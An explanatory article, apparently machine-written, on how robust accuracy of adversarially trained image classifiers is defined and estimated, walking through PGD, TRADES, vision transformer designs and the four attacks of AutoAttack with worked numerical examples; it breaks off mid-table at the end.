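# AutoAttack accuracy as the robustness metric for adversarially trained vision transformers on ImageNet and CIFAR

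## What clean accuracy and robust accuracy measure

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can alter that label, and an attacker who knows the model can compute such changes. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training, the best-established defence, trains the classifier on these examples.

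Papers usually report both clean accuracy and robust accuracy for each model. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, so papers report an estimate, most often the model's accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The test images usually come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which hold 32×32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes.

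### Which changes count

Treat an image $x$ as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The classifier $f$ gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest. Suppose it gets $x$ right, with label $y$. In the definition of Croce and Hein, another image $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if three things hold:

- the highest-scoring class for $x'$ is not $y$,
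- the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is at most ε,
- every value in $x'$ still lies between 0 and 1, so that $x'$ is an image at all.

The last two conditions make up the threat model, the set of images the attacker may use. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Most papers use one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |x'_i - x_i|$. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$.

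The budgets are set by convention. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the public leaderboard of that name, uses ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet, and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. The denominator is 255 because computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change the red, green and blue values of every pixel by up to 8 levels each, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, while a red value of 3 can only end between 0 and 11 because it can't go below 0. Papers may write this same budget as 8 on the 0–255 scale, or as 8/255 or a rounded 0.031 on the 0–1 scale.

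An ℓ2 budget is harder to picture than an ℓ∞ budget because the attacker can spread it across the image or concentrate it. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change every value by about 2.3 levels out of 255, or change a single value by half its range, which is more than the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. A change of 8 levels in every value fits the ℓ∞ budget but has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget. Because each threat model allows changes that the other rules out, a score under one cannot stand in for a score under the other.

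Croce and colleagues use perturbation budgets from the literature that are small enough to leave the true label unchanged. Robust accuracy is only meaningful under that condition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier can withstand. Small budgets also exclude rotations, colour shifts and many other changes that wouldn't fool a person, so resistance to small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the everyday sense.

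### The formulas, and why attacks overestimate

Take $n$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and $\Delta_i$ for the set of changes that the threat model allows for image $i$. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k f_k(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \Delta_i} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k f_k(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big]$$

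The minimum makes robust accuracy a worst-case measure. If any allowed change to an image produces a wrong label, the term for that image is 0, even if the model withstands every other change. Leaving the image unchanged is always allowed, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) expresses the same relation in terms of errors. Robust error equals natural error (the share of clean images the model misclassifies) plus boundary error (the share of images the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary).

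Croce and colleagues point out that computing the minimum over $\Delta_i$ exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with a single layer. An attack instead searches $\Delta_i$ and returns one change $\tilde\delta_i$. The minimum over a set is never larger than the value at any member of the set, so accuracy at the points an attack returns is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the attack succeeds on an image, it produces a specific adversarial example that anyone can check by feeding it to the model. If it fails, an adversarial example may still exist, because the attack has tried only a few points in a space of thousands of dimensions.

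Accuracy under a weak attack can be well above true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 and measured 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. The network's true robust accuracy on those images is therefore at most 45.8%, but the experiment doesn't show how much lower it could be. An ensemble such as AutoAttack can tighten this upper bound by running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail, but the result is still an upper bound.

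Certified methods instead give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for some images, that no allowed change alters the predicted label. Croce and colleagues leave these bounds out of their benchmark because they are often far below the true value, especially for models that were not trained for certification.

Robust accuracy is calculated over the whole test set, including images the model misclassifies without an attack. Suppose a model correctly classifies eight of ten test images, and an attack finds adversarial examples for three of those eight. Five images are still classified correctly, so the estimated robust accuracy is 5/10, or 50%. The two images the model got wrong from the start count as failures because the attacker doesn't need to change them. Attack software usually skips such images, which makes it easy to divide by eight by mistake.

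The fraction 5/8 is the survival rate, the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack. Multiplying it by clean accuracy gives robust accuracy (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). Survival rate is misleading as a headline number because a bad classifier can score highly on it. A model that predicts "cat" for every CIFAR-10 image has a survival rate of 100%, because no attack can change its prediction, but its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both only 10%.

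### PGD and adversarial training

The basic search procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the gradient of a smooth loss $L$, because accuracy jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful slope. The loss grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. Under the ℓ∞ threat model, PGD runs as follows.

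1. Start at the image, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, keeping the model's weights fixed.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip each value back to within ε of the original, and to the range 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

As a formula, with Π for the clipping:

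$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

For CIFAR-10 training, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 pixel levels each, with a budget of 8. If a pixel value is originally 120 and the attack starts it at 125, one upward step takes it to 127 and a second to 129, which is then clipped to the limit of 128 (120 + 8). Under ℓ2, each step follows the direction of the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer than that.

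Adversarial training puts this search inside the ordinary training loop. With θ for the model's weights, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately for each batch of training images. The outer minimum is the usual training problem of adjusting the weights to lower the loss, with the perturbed images held fixed. Because the worst-case perturbation changes whenever the weights do, alternating between the two doesn't obviously make progress on the combined objective. Danskin's theorem guarantees progress for smooth functions and exact maxima. Real networks satisfy neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, and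 Zhang and colleagues put the resulting slowdown at typically more than tenfold.

To test how well PGD solves the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. That conjecture was too optimistic as a guide to testing, because Croce and Hein found cases where PGD badly overestimates robustness. They traced these to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, so an evaluation needs more than the attack used in training.

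TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, changes the training objective. Plain adversarial training asks for the correct label on the perturbed image. TRADES asks for the correct label on the clean image and, as a separate term, for similar predictions on the clean and the perturbed image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

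Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the model's list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ and allow other losses in the second term; the version with β and KL appears in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). The first term targets natural error, and the second targets boundary error by pushing the decision boundary away from the data. The second term doesn't use labels, so it can include unlabelled images. PGD again does the inner search, but it has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the clean image the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

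### Why the two accuracies come as a pair

The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked each model with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031.

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
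| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Early gains in robustness sacrifice less clean accuracy than later ones. Raising the value from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 6. All four rows come from the same network and method, and someone who saw only the right-hand column would miss the loss in clean accuracy. Looking only at clean accuracy is more misleading. In the same paper, a CIFAR-10 model trained on randomly noisy images reached 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% under PGD.

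In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that the data themselves can cause the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, and prove that they do in a toy problem. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many weak features are almost pure noise, but the average of each is shifted towards the label by a tiny amount η. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, their mean has the right sign more than 99% of the time, so a classifier that averages them beats one that relies on the strong feature. But an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature so that its average is equally far in the wrong direction, and the averaging classifier is then wrong more than 99% of the time. A change of 0.06 is too small to flip the sign of the strong feature, which is ±1.

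No classifier can avoid this tradeoff, however much training data it has. After the attack, an image with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unattacked image of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that gets the first right must get the second wrong. The theorem limits a classifier with clean accuracy of 1 − δ to a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. For example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both.

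The evidence that photographs behave like this is mixed. Tsipras and colleagues themselves found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training images are few, most clearly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.1, Zhang and colleagues gained over four points of robust accuracy and lost a quarter of a point of clean accuracy. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) dropped the heavy image distortions customary in transformer training and gained robust accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy. The trade-off therefore describes what happens when someone adjusts the balance between clean and robust accuracy within a given method. Changing the method can raise both, so both numbers are needed to tell whether a gain in robust accuracy came with a loss of clean accuracy.

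### Vision transformers

These definitions apply whatever the architecture of $f$. For most of the history above, $f$ was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so has a bias toward local patterns built into every layer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, ViT, which has much less of this bias. ViT cuts the image into square patches; a 224×224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, or token. The model adds a learned position vector to each token and puts an extra "class" token in front, whose final state gives the prediction. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, self-attention lets every token take a weighted average of information from all the others, with weights computed from the tokens themselves, and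 a small network then processes each token separately. Because ViT has so little built in about images, it was a few points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, and it needed larger datasets to overtake them. DeiT keeps essentially the same design and adds a training recipe, heavy on image distortions, that makes ImageNet alone sufficient.

The computation needed to compare every patch with every other grows with the square of the number of patches. Swin, introduced in *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), starts with finer 4×4 patches but restricts attention to windows of 7×7 patches. Alternate layers shift the windows by about half their width so that information can cross the borders, and deeper stages merge neighbouring patches into coarser ones. *XCiT* (El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) computes attention weights between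 feature channels instead of between patches. Information then passes between patches only indirectly, through statistics over the whole image, so each layer adds small 3×3 convolutions that link neighbouring patches. In both designs, computation grows only in proportion to the number of patches.

The stem, the part of the model before the first transformer block, also matters for the robustness literature. In ViT it is a single layer that cuts the image into patches and embeds them. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021) replaced it with a convolutional stem, a short stack of overlapping 3×3 convolutions that reduces a 224×224 image to the same 14×14 grid of tokens. They removed one transformer block to keep the computation equal. ImageNet clean accuracy rose by about 1 to 2 points, and training became much less sensitive to the choice of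 optimiser and learning rate. They call the convolutional stem more robust because of this reduced sensitivity, not because it resists adversarial attacks.

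## How AutoAttack works, step by step

AutoAttack treats all of these architectures alike. It needs a function that turns images into logits, the model's raw class scores, and three of its four attacks also need the gradients of those logits with respect to the pixel values. The attacks are:

- APGD-CE, a form of PGD that sets its own step size and climbs the cross-entropy loss
- APGD-DLR, the same search on another loss, the difference of logits ratio
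- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary
- Square Attack, which recolours random squares of the image and uses no gradients

Croce and Hein built the two APGD attacks to correct the faults they had found in PGD, its fixed step size and its loss function. They added two existing attacks, FAB and Square Attack, because these search in different ways and tend to fail on different models. They chose every setting in advance, so the user supplies only a model, labelled test images and a threat model.

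### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD) begins with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. Any fixed step size is a compromise, because large steps cross the allowed region quickly but overshoot peaks in the loss, while small steps climb well but only near the starting point. When Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε, the loss tended to level off early, at a lower value than APGD reached.

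Each iteration has two parts. With $L$ for the loss, $\eta^t$ for the current step size and Π for the clipping to the allowed region, the update under ℓ∞ is

$$u^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta^t\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x^t))\big)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + 0.75\,(u^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big)$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second line moves three quarters of the way to the resulting point and adds a quarter of the previous move as momentum. Under ℓ2, the gradient divided by its length replaces its sign. The first iteration has no previous move, so it is a plain PGD step.

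Suppose the last iteration raised a pixel from its original value of 120 to 124. The step size is 4 levels, and the gradient now points down. PGD would return the value to 120. APGD moves it by 0.75 × (−4) + 0.25 × 4 = −2, to 122, so the momentum makes the reversal smaller.

The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the range allowed for each pixel value, or 16 levels with a budget of 8. A PGD step of this size moves every value with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range, wherever it was before. Croce and Hein included the momentum term partly because these early steps are large.

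APGD checks its progress at checkpoints, which come at set fractions $p_j$ of the total number of iterations $N$:

$$w_j = \lceil p_j N \rceil, \quad p_0 = 0, \quad p_1 = 0.22, \quad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06)$$

With 100 iterations the first interval lasts 22 iterations, and each later one is 3 shorter until the minimum of 6 takes over. The intervals are therefore 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, which puts the checkpoints at iterations 0, 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval leaves time to explore the whole allowed region with large steps. At each checkpoint after the start, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

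1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. APGD kept the same step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

At iteration 22, for example, 75% of the steps is 16.5, so APGD halves the step size if 16 or fewer steps raised the loss. The second condition detects cycles. A search that repeatedly raises the loss three times and then falls back to where it began has raised the loss in exactly 75% of its steps, so it could pass the first test indefinitely without making progress.

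Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the image with the highest loss so far. Shorter steps search a smaller neighbourhood, and that image is the most promising place to search. If APGD halved the step size at all eight checkpoints, the step size would fall from 16 levels to a sixteenth of a level.

The checkpoints are set as fractions of the total number of iterations, so the schedule scales with the length of the run. A run of 1,000 iterations explores for 220 before the first check. Stopping it after 100 iterations therefore differs from running APGD with a budget of 100. Croce and Hein found that the loss rises more slowly in longer runs but ends higher.

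### Why cross-entropy gradients vanish

A good step size is no use if the gradient is zero. Write $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ for the probability that the model gives it. The cross-entropy loss for correct class $y$ is

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Since the probabilities sum to 1, its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y)$$

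Every term in the sum contains the probability of a wrong class. When the model is almost certain of the correct class, all of these probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient.

Suppose a model gives four classes the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. The wrong classes share about 14% of the probability, which is enough for a usable gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives (500, 300, 100, 0). This never changes a decision, because the classes stay in the same order, but it reduces the largest wrong-class probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Neural networks usually run in single precision, which cannot hold positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores all three wrong-class probabilities as exactly zero.

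Under ℓ∞, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would do no harm in exact arithmetic. But if rounding makes the gradient exactly zero, PGD has no sign to follow and doesn't move. The model then looks robust even though its adversarial examples still exist, which is one form of gradient masking.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Just dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. APGD's adaptive step size can't fix this problem. The model's accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under APGD on cross-entropy, but only 41.16% under APGD on the targeted DLR loss.

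### The DLR loss

One alternative to cross-entropy is the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct one. It is negative while the model is right and positive once it is wrong, so it corresponds directly to the decision. It still grows and shrinks with the logits, though, so an extreme enough scale could cause numerical trouble here too. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by another difference between logits:

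$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit, $z_{\pi_2}$ the second highest, and so on. For the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is again −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are both differences.

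| Logits | Total wrong-class probability | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.14 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10, 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100, 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.5 |

When the model classifies an image correctly, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. It approaches 0 as the largest wrong-class logit approaches the correct-class logit, and it becomes positive when the wrong-class logit is larger. If the first two logits in the example swapped places, the loss would be +0.5.

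The denominator also affects where the search goes. Raising the second logit from 3 to 4 increases the loss from −0.5 to −0.25, while lowering the third from 1 to 0 increases it only to −0.4. The search therefore tends toward images on which one wrong class scores close to the correct one and the rest score far lower. In Croce and Hein's model-by-model comparison, attacks using the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks using DLR, and at most 5 points lower.

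The targeted form pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\text{Targeted-DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

With the same logits, the denominator is 5 − (1 + 0)/2 = 4.5. The loss is −2/4.5 ≈ −0.44 when the target is the second class, −4/4.5 ≈ −0.89 for the third, and −5/4.5 ≈ −1.11 for the fourth. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves all three values unchanged.

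The new denominator prevents the loss from becoming constant. With the old one, targeting the third class would give −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1. The loss would be −1 for any logits that rank the correct class first and the target third, so its gradient would be zero. The averaged denominator uses a fourth logit, so the targeted loss needs at least four classes.

### FAB

APGD searches for any change within a fixed budget ε that causes an error, while FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, searches for the smallest change that causes one. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed FAB around the decision boundary, the surface where the correct class ties with another for the highest logit. Within AutoAttack, FAB succeeds on an image if the change it finds is no larger than ε.

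The boundary of a deep network is curved and has no simple formula. FAB replaces it with a flat approximation, which it recomputes at every iteration. Near the current image $x^i$, the points where class $l$ ties with the correct class $y$ are roughly the points $v$ that satisfy

$$z_l(x^i) - z_y(x^i) + \big\langle \nabla z_l(x^i) - \nabla z_y(x^i),\; v - x^i \big\rangle = 0$$

This equation describes a hyperplane, the many-dimensional equivalent of a flat sheet. Its distance from the current image is

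$$d_l = \frac{|z_l(x^i) - z_y(x^i)|}{\|\nabla z_l(x^i) - \nabla z_y(x^i)\|_q}$$

Under ℓ∞, $q$ is 1, so the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Suppose the two logits differ by 2 and that sum is 100. The distance is 2/100 = 0.02, or about 5 pixel levels. If the flat approximation is accurate, changing each pixel value by about 5 levels reaches the boundary, well within a budget of 8.

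One iteration of FAB goes as follows.

1. Choose a wrong class. The untargeted version takes the one with the nearest hyperplane, and the targeted version keeps to a fixed class.
2. Find the point on the hyperplane closest to the current image $x^i$, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Call the move to that point $\delta^i$.
3. Do the same from the original image $x_{\text{orig}}$, and call that move $\delta_{\text{orig}}$.
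4. Take a weighted average of the two points, with a slight overshoot.
5. If the model gets the new image wrong, keep a copy if it is the closest error so far, then move 10% of the way back to the original.

The formula for step 4, with $s$ for the overshoot and $a$ for the weight on the original image, is

$$x^{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big((1-a)(x^i + s\,\delta^i) + a\,(x_{\text{orig}} + s\,\delta_{\text{orig}})\big), \quad a = \min\left(\frac{\|\delta^i\|}{\|\delta^i\| + \|\delta_{\text{orig}}\|},\; a_{\max}\right)$$

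The move from the original image keeps the change small. DeepFool, an earlier attack that uses the same flat approximation, works only from the current image and stops at the first error, so it usually ends up further from the original than necessary. FAB's weight $a$ shrinks as the current image nears the boundary, because the flat approximation is most reliable close to the point where FAB computed it. For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein capped the weight at 0.1 and set $s$ to 1.05, an overshoot of 5%. For a reduced version of ImageNet, they used 0.05 and 1.3.

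Step 5 lets the search continue after its first success. If FAB finds an error at a distance of 10 levels, the backward move brings the image to 9 levels, and the next iteration looks for the boundary from there. Repeating this moves the search along the boundary towards the original image. After the last iteration, FAB takes the closest error and tries three more times to shorten the change. Each time, it estimates where the two logits are equal on the straight line back to the original.

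FAB has no step size to tune, and the scale of the logits doesn't affect it. In the numerical example, multiplying the logits by 100 turns 2/100 into 200/10,000, which is the same distance. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss. PGD on cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy. After they divided the logits by a million, the same attack left 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced that to 2.5%. FAB left 0.3% without rescaling or tuning.

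But it needs useful gradients. If the logits change abruptly between neighbouring images, a linear approximation at one image is inaccurate for most of the images around it, and Square Attack covers that case.

### Square Attack

Square Attack is a black-box attack: it submits images to the model and reads off the scores, without access to weights or gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built it on random search, one of the simplest methods in optimisation. The attack makes a random change, keeps it if the result is better, and otherwise discards it. It measures progress by how far the correct class is ahead of the best wrong class:

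$$L(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x)$$

The attack lowers this number, and it succeeds when the number falls below zero. Under ℓ∞ the procedure is:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, add ε or subtract ε at random.
2. Pick a random position for a square of side $h$.
3. For each colour channel, choose +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every value in the square.
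4. Clip each value back to within ε of the original and to the range 0 to 1.
5. Keep the new image if $L$ has fallen. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the model makes an error or the queries run out.

Adding 2ε to a value that may only move by ε, then clipping the result, always puts the value at the top of its allowed range. With a budget of 8 levels, for example, a value that was originally 120 is at either 112 or 128 after the first step. Adding 16 takes 112 to 128, and it takes 128 to 144, which the clipping returns to 128. One draw therefore sets a whole square of one colour channel to the same extreme, and the attack uses nearly the whole budget at every step. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this because successful ℓ∞ changes usually have almost every value at one of the two extremes.

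The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. A square covering a fraction $p$ of a $w \times w$ image has side $w\sqrt{p}$, rounded to a whole number. The original schedule for 10,000 queries halves $p$ at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. AutoAttack starts at $p = 0.8$ and follows this schedule but stops at 5,000 queries, after six halvings. On a 224×224 image the side falls from 200 pixels to 25, and on a CIFAR image from 29 to 4.

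Under ℓ2, the pixel values share one budget, so the attack cannot set each of them to an extreme. It picks two windows at random, removes the existing change from one, and uses the freed budget to change the other.

Shape and colour strongly affect how quickly the search succeeds. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 73 queries on average with single-colour squares, but 401 when they changed the same number of randomly scattered pixels, each with its own random signs. They argue that, among shapes of equal area, a square fits a small square convolutional filter in the most positions, so it can strongly affect the most filter outputs. They also found convolutional networks especially sensitive to the stripes. The attack predates ViT, and their argument applies to ViT only partly, because ViT's first layer also takes weighted sums over square blocks, but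 the blocks don't overlap.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can expose gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it with ℓ2 perturbations on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. At ε = 2, the network kept 59.8% accuracy against PGD with 100 random restarts, but only 16.7% against a single run of Square Attack. On most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, where gradients are informative, Square Attack is the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks. AutoAttack includes it mainly to catch models on which the gradient-based attacks fail.

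### The standard version

An AutoAttack score normally comes from the standard version. *AutoAttack*, the code documentation by Croce and Hein (2020), lists the four attacks in this version. Each run of the three gradient-based attacks lasts 100 iterations.

| Attack | What it optimises | Runs per image | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE, untargeted | Cross-entropy | 1 | 100 iterations |
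| APGD-DLR, targeted | Targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| FAB, targeted | Size of the change | 9, one per target class | 100 iterations |
| Square Attack, untargeted | Margin | 1 | Up to 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 999 on ImageNet. A targeted run succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, even one other than the target.

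AutoAttack includes targeted attacks partly to reduce computation. Untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every logit with respect to every pixel value to find the nearest boundary. For ImageNet, that is 1,000 gradients of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries each, or about 150 million numbers per image at each iteration. Targeted FAB needs only the gradient of the difference between two logits, so the amount of computation in a run doesn't depend on the number of classes.

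The targeted attacks are also more effective on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five randomly restarted untargeted runs, and the targeted runs gave lower accuracy on 35 of 36 models for APGD-DLR and 29 of 32 for FAB. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255, switching APGD-DLR from untargeted to targeted lowered accuracy from 32.0% to 27.7%. For one CIFAR-10 defence, the drop was more than 12 points. This is plausibly because an untargeted search keeps moving toward whichever class is closest at the start, even when another class turns out to be easier to reach.

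The untargeted versions usually did better on MNIST, but Square Attack beat both versions there, so Croce and Hein chose targeted attacks for the ensemble. They left the cross-entropy attack untargeted because that form is widely used and gave the best results on randomised defences. The standard version has included targeted APGD-DLR and targeted FAB only since August 2020, so earlier AutoAttack scores may come from a different ensemble.

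### The plus and rand versions

The "plus" version is a more expensive test for the same kind of model. It runs six attacks:

- untargeted APGD-CE, with 5 restarts
- untargeted APGD-DLR, with 5 restarts
- untargeted FAB, with 5 restarts
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries
- targeted APGD-DLR, with 9 target classes
- targeted FAB, with 9 target classes

The "plus" version contains everything in the standard version and adds the untargeted forms of DLR and FAB, along with extra starting points for cross-entropy. Restarts help when the result of a search depends on where it begins. Unlike the standard version, "plus" has to compute a gradient for every class because it includes untargeted FAB, which makes it impractical for ImageNet.

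The "rand" version is for classifiers that use random numbers during prediction, for example by adding noise to the input. Such a model's label and gradient for the same image can change from one pass to the next, so the image may be classified correctly once and wrongly the next time. The "rand" version runs only untargeted APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, once each. At every iteration it averages 20 gradients computed at the same image, a technique called Expectation over Transformation, so that each step raises the average loss over the model's randomness.

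FAB is unsuitable for randomised defences because it stops on or just beyond the decision boundary, where a little noise can restore the correct label. Cross-entropy is better suited because raising it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class even after the label has changed. In Croce and Hein's tests of these defences, APGD on cross-entropy was the strongest single attack, closely followed by APGD on DLR. They also tried a modified Square Attack that accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 passes. It was far weaker, and the released "rand" version of AutoAttack leaves it out.

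"Plus" is a stronger form of the standard test, but "rand" has fewer attacks than the standard test and would be a weaker test for an ordinary deterministic model.

### The worst-case count

AutoAttack combines the attacks image by image. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly without an attack and all four attacks then fail on it. With $\hat{y}(x)$ for the model's predicted label and $x_i^{(a)}$ for the image that attack $a$ produces from $x_i$,

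$$\text{AutoAttack accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x_i) = y_i] \prod_{a=1}^{4} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x_i^{(a)}) = y_i]$$

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, so once one attack succeeds, further attacks on that image can't change the score. To save time, AutoAttack runs the attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images on which all earlier attacks failed.

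Croce and colleagues' RobustBench tutorial shows the count on a small scale. It tests a network by Carmon and colleagues on 50 CIFAR-10 test images, using a low-compute custom version of AutoAttack with only two attacks, APGD-CE and untargeted APGD-DLR.

| Stage | Images attacked | New errors | Images still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 4 | 46 | 46/50 = 92% |
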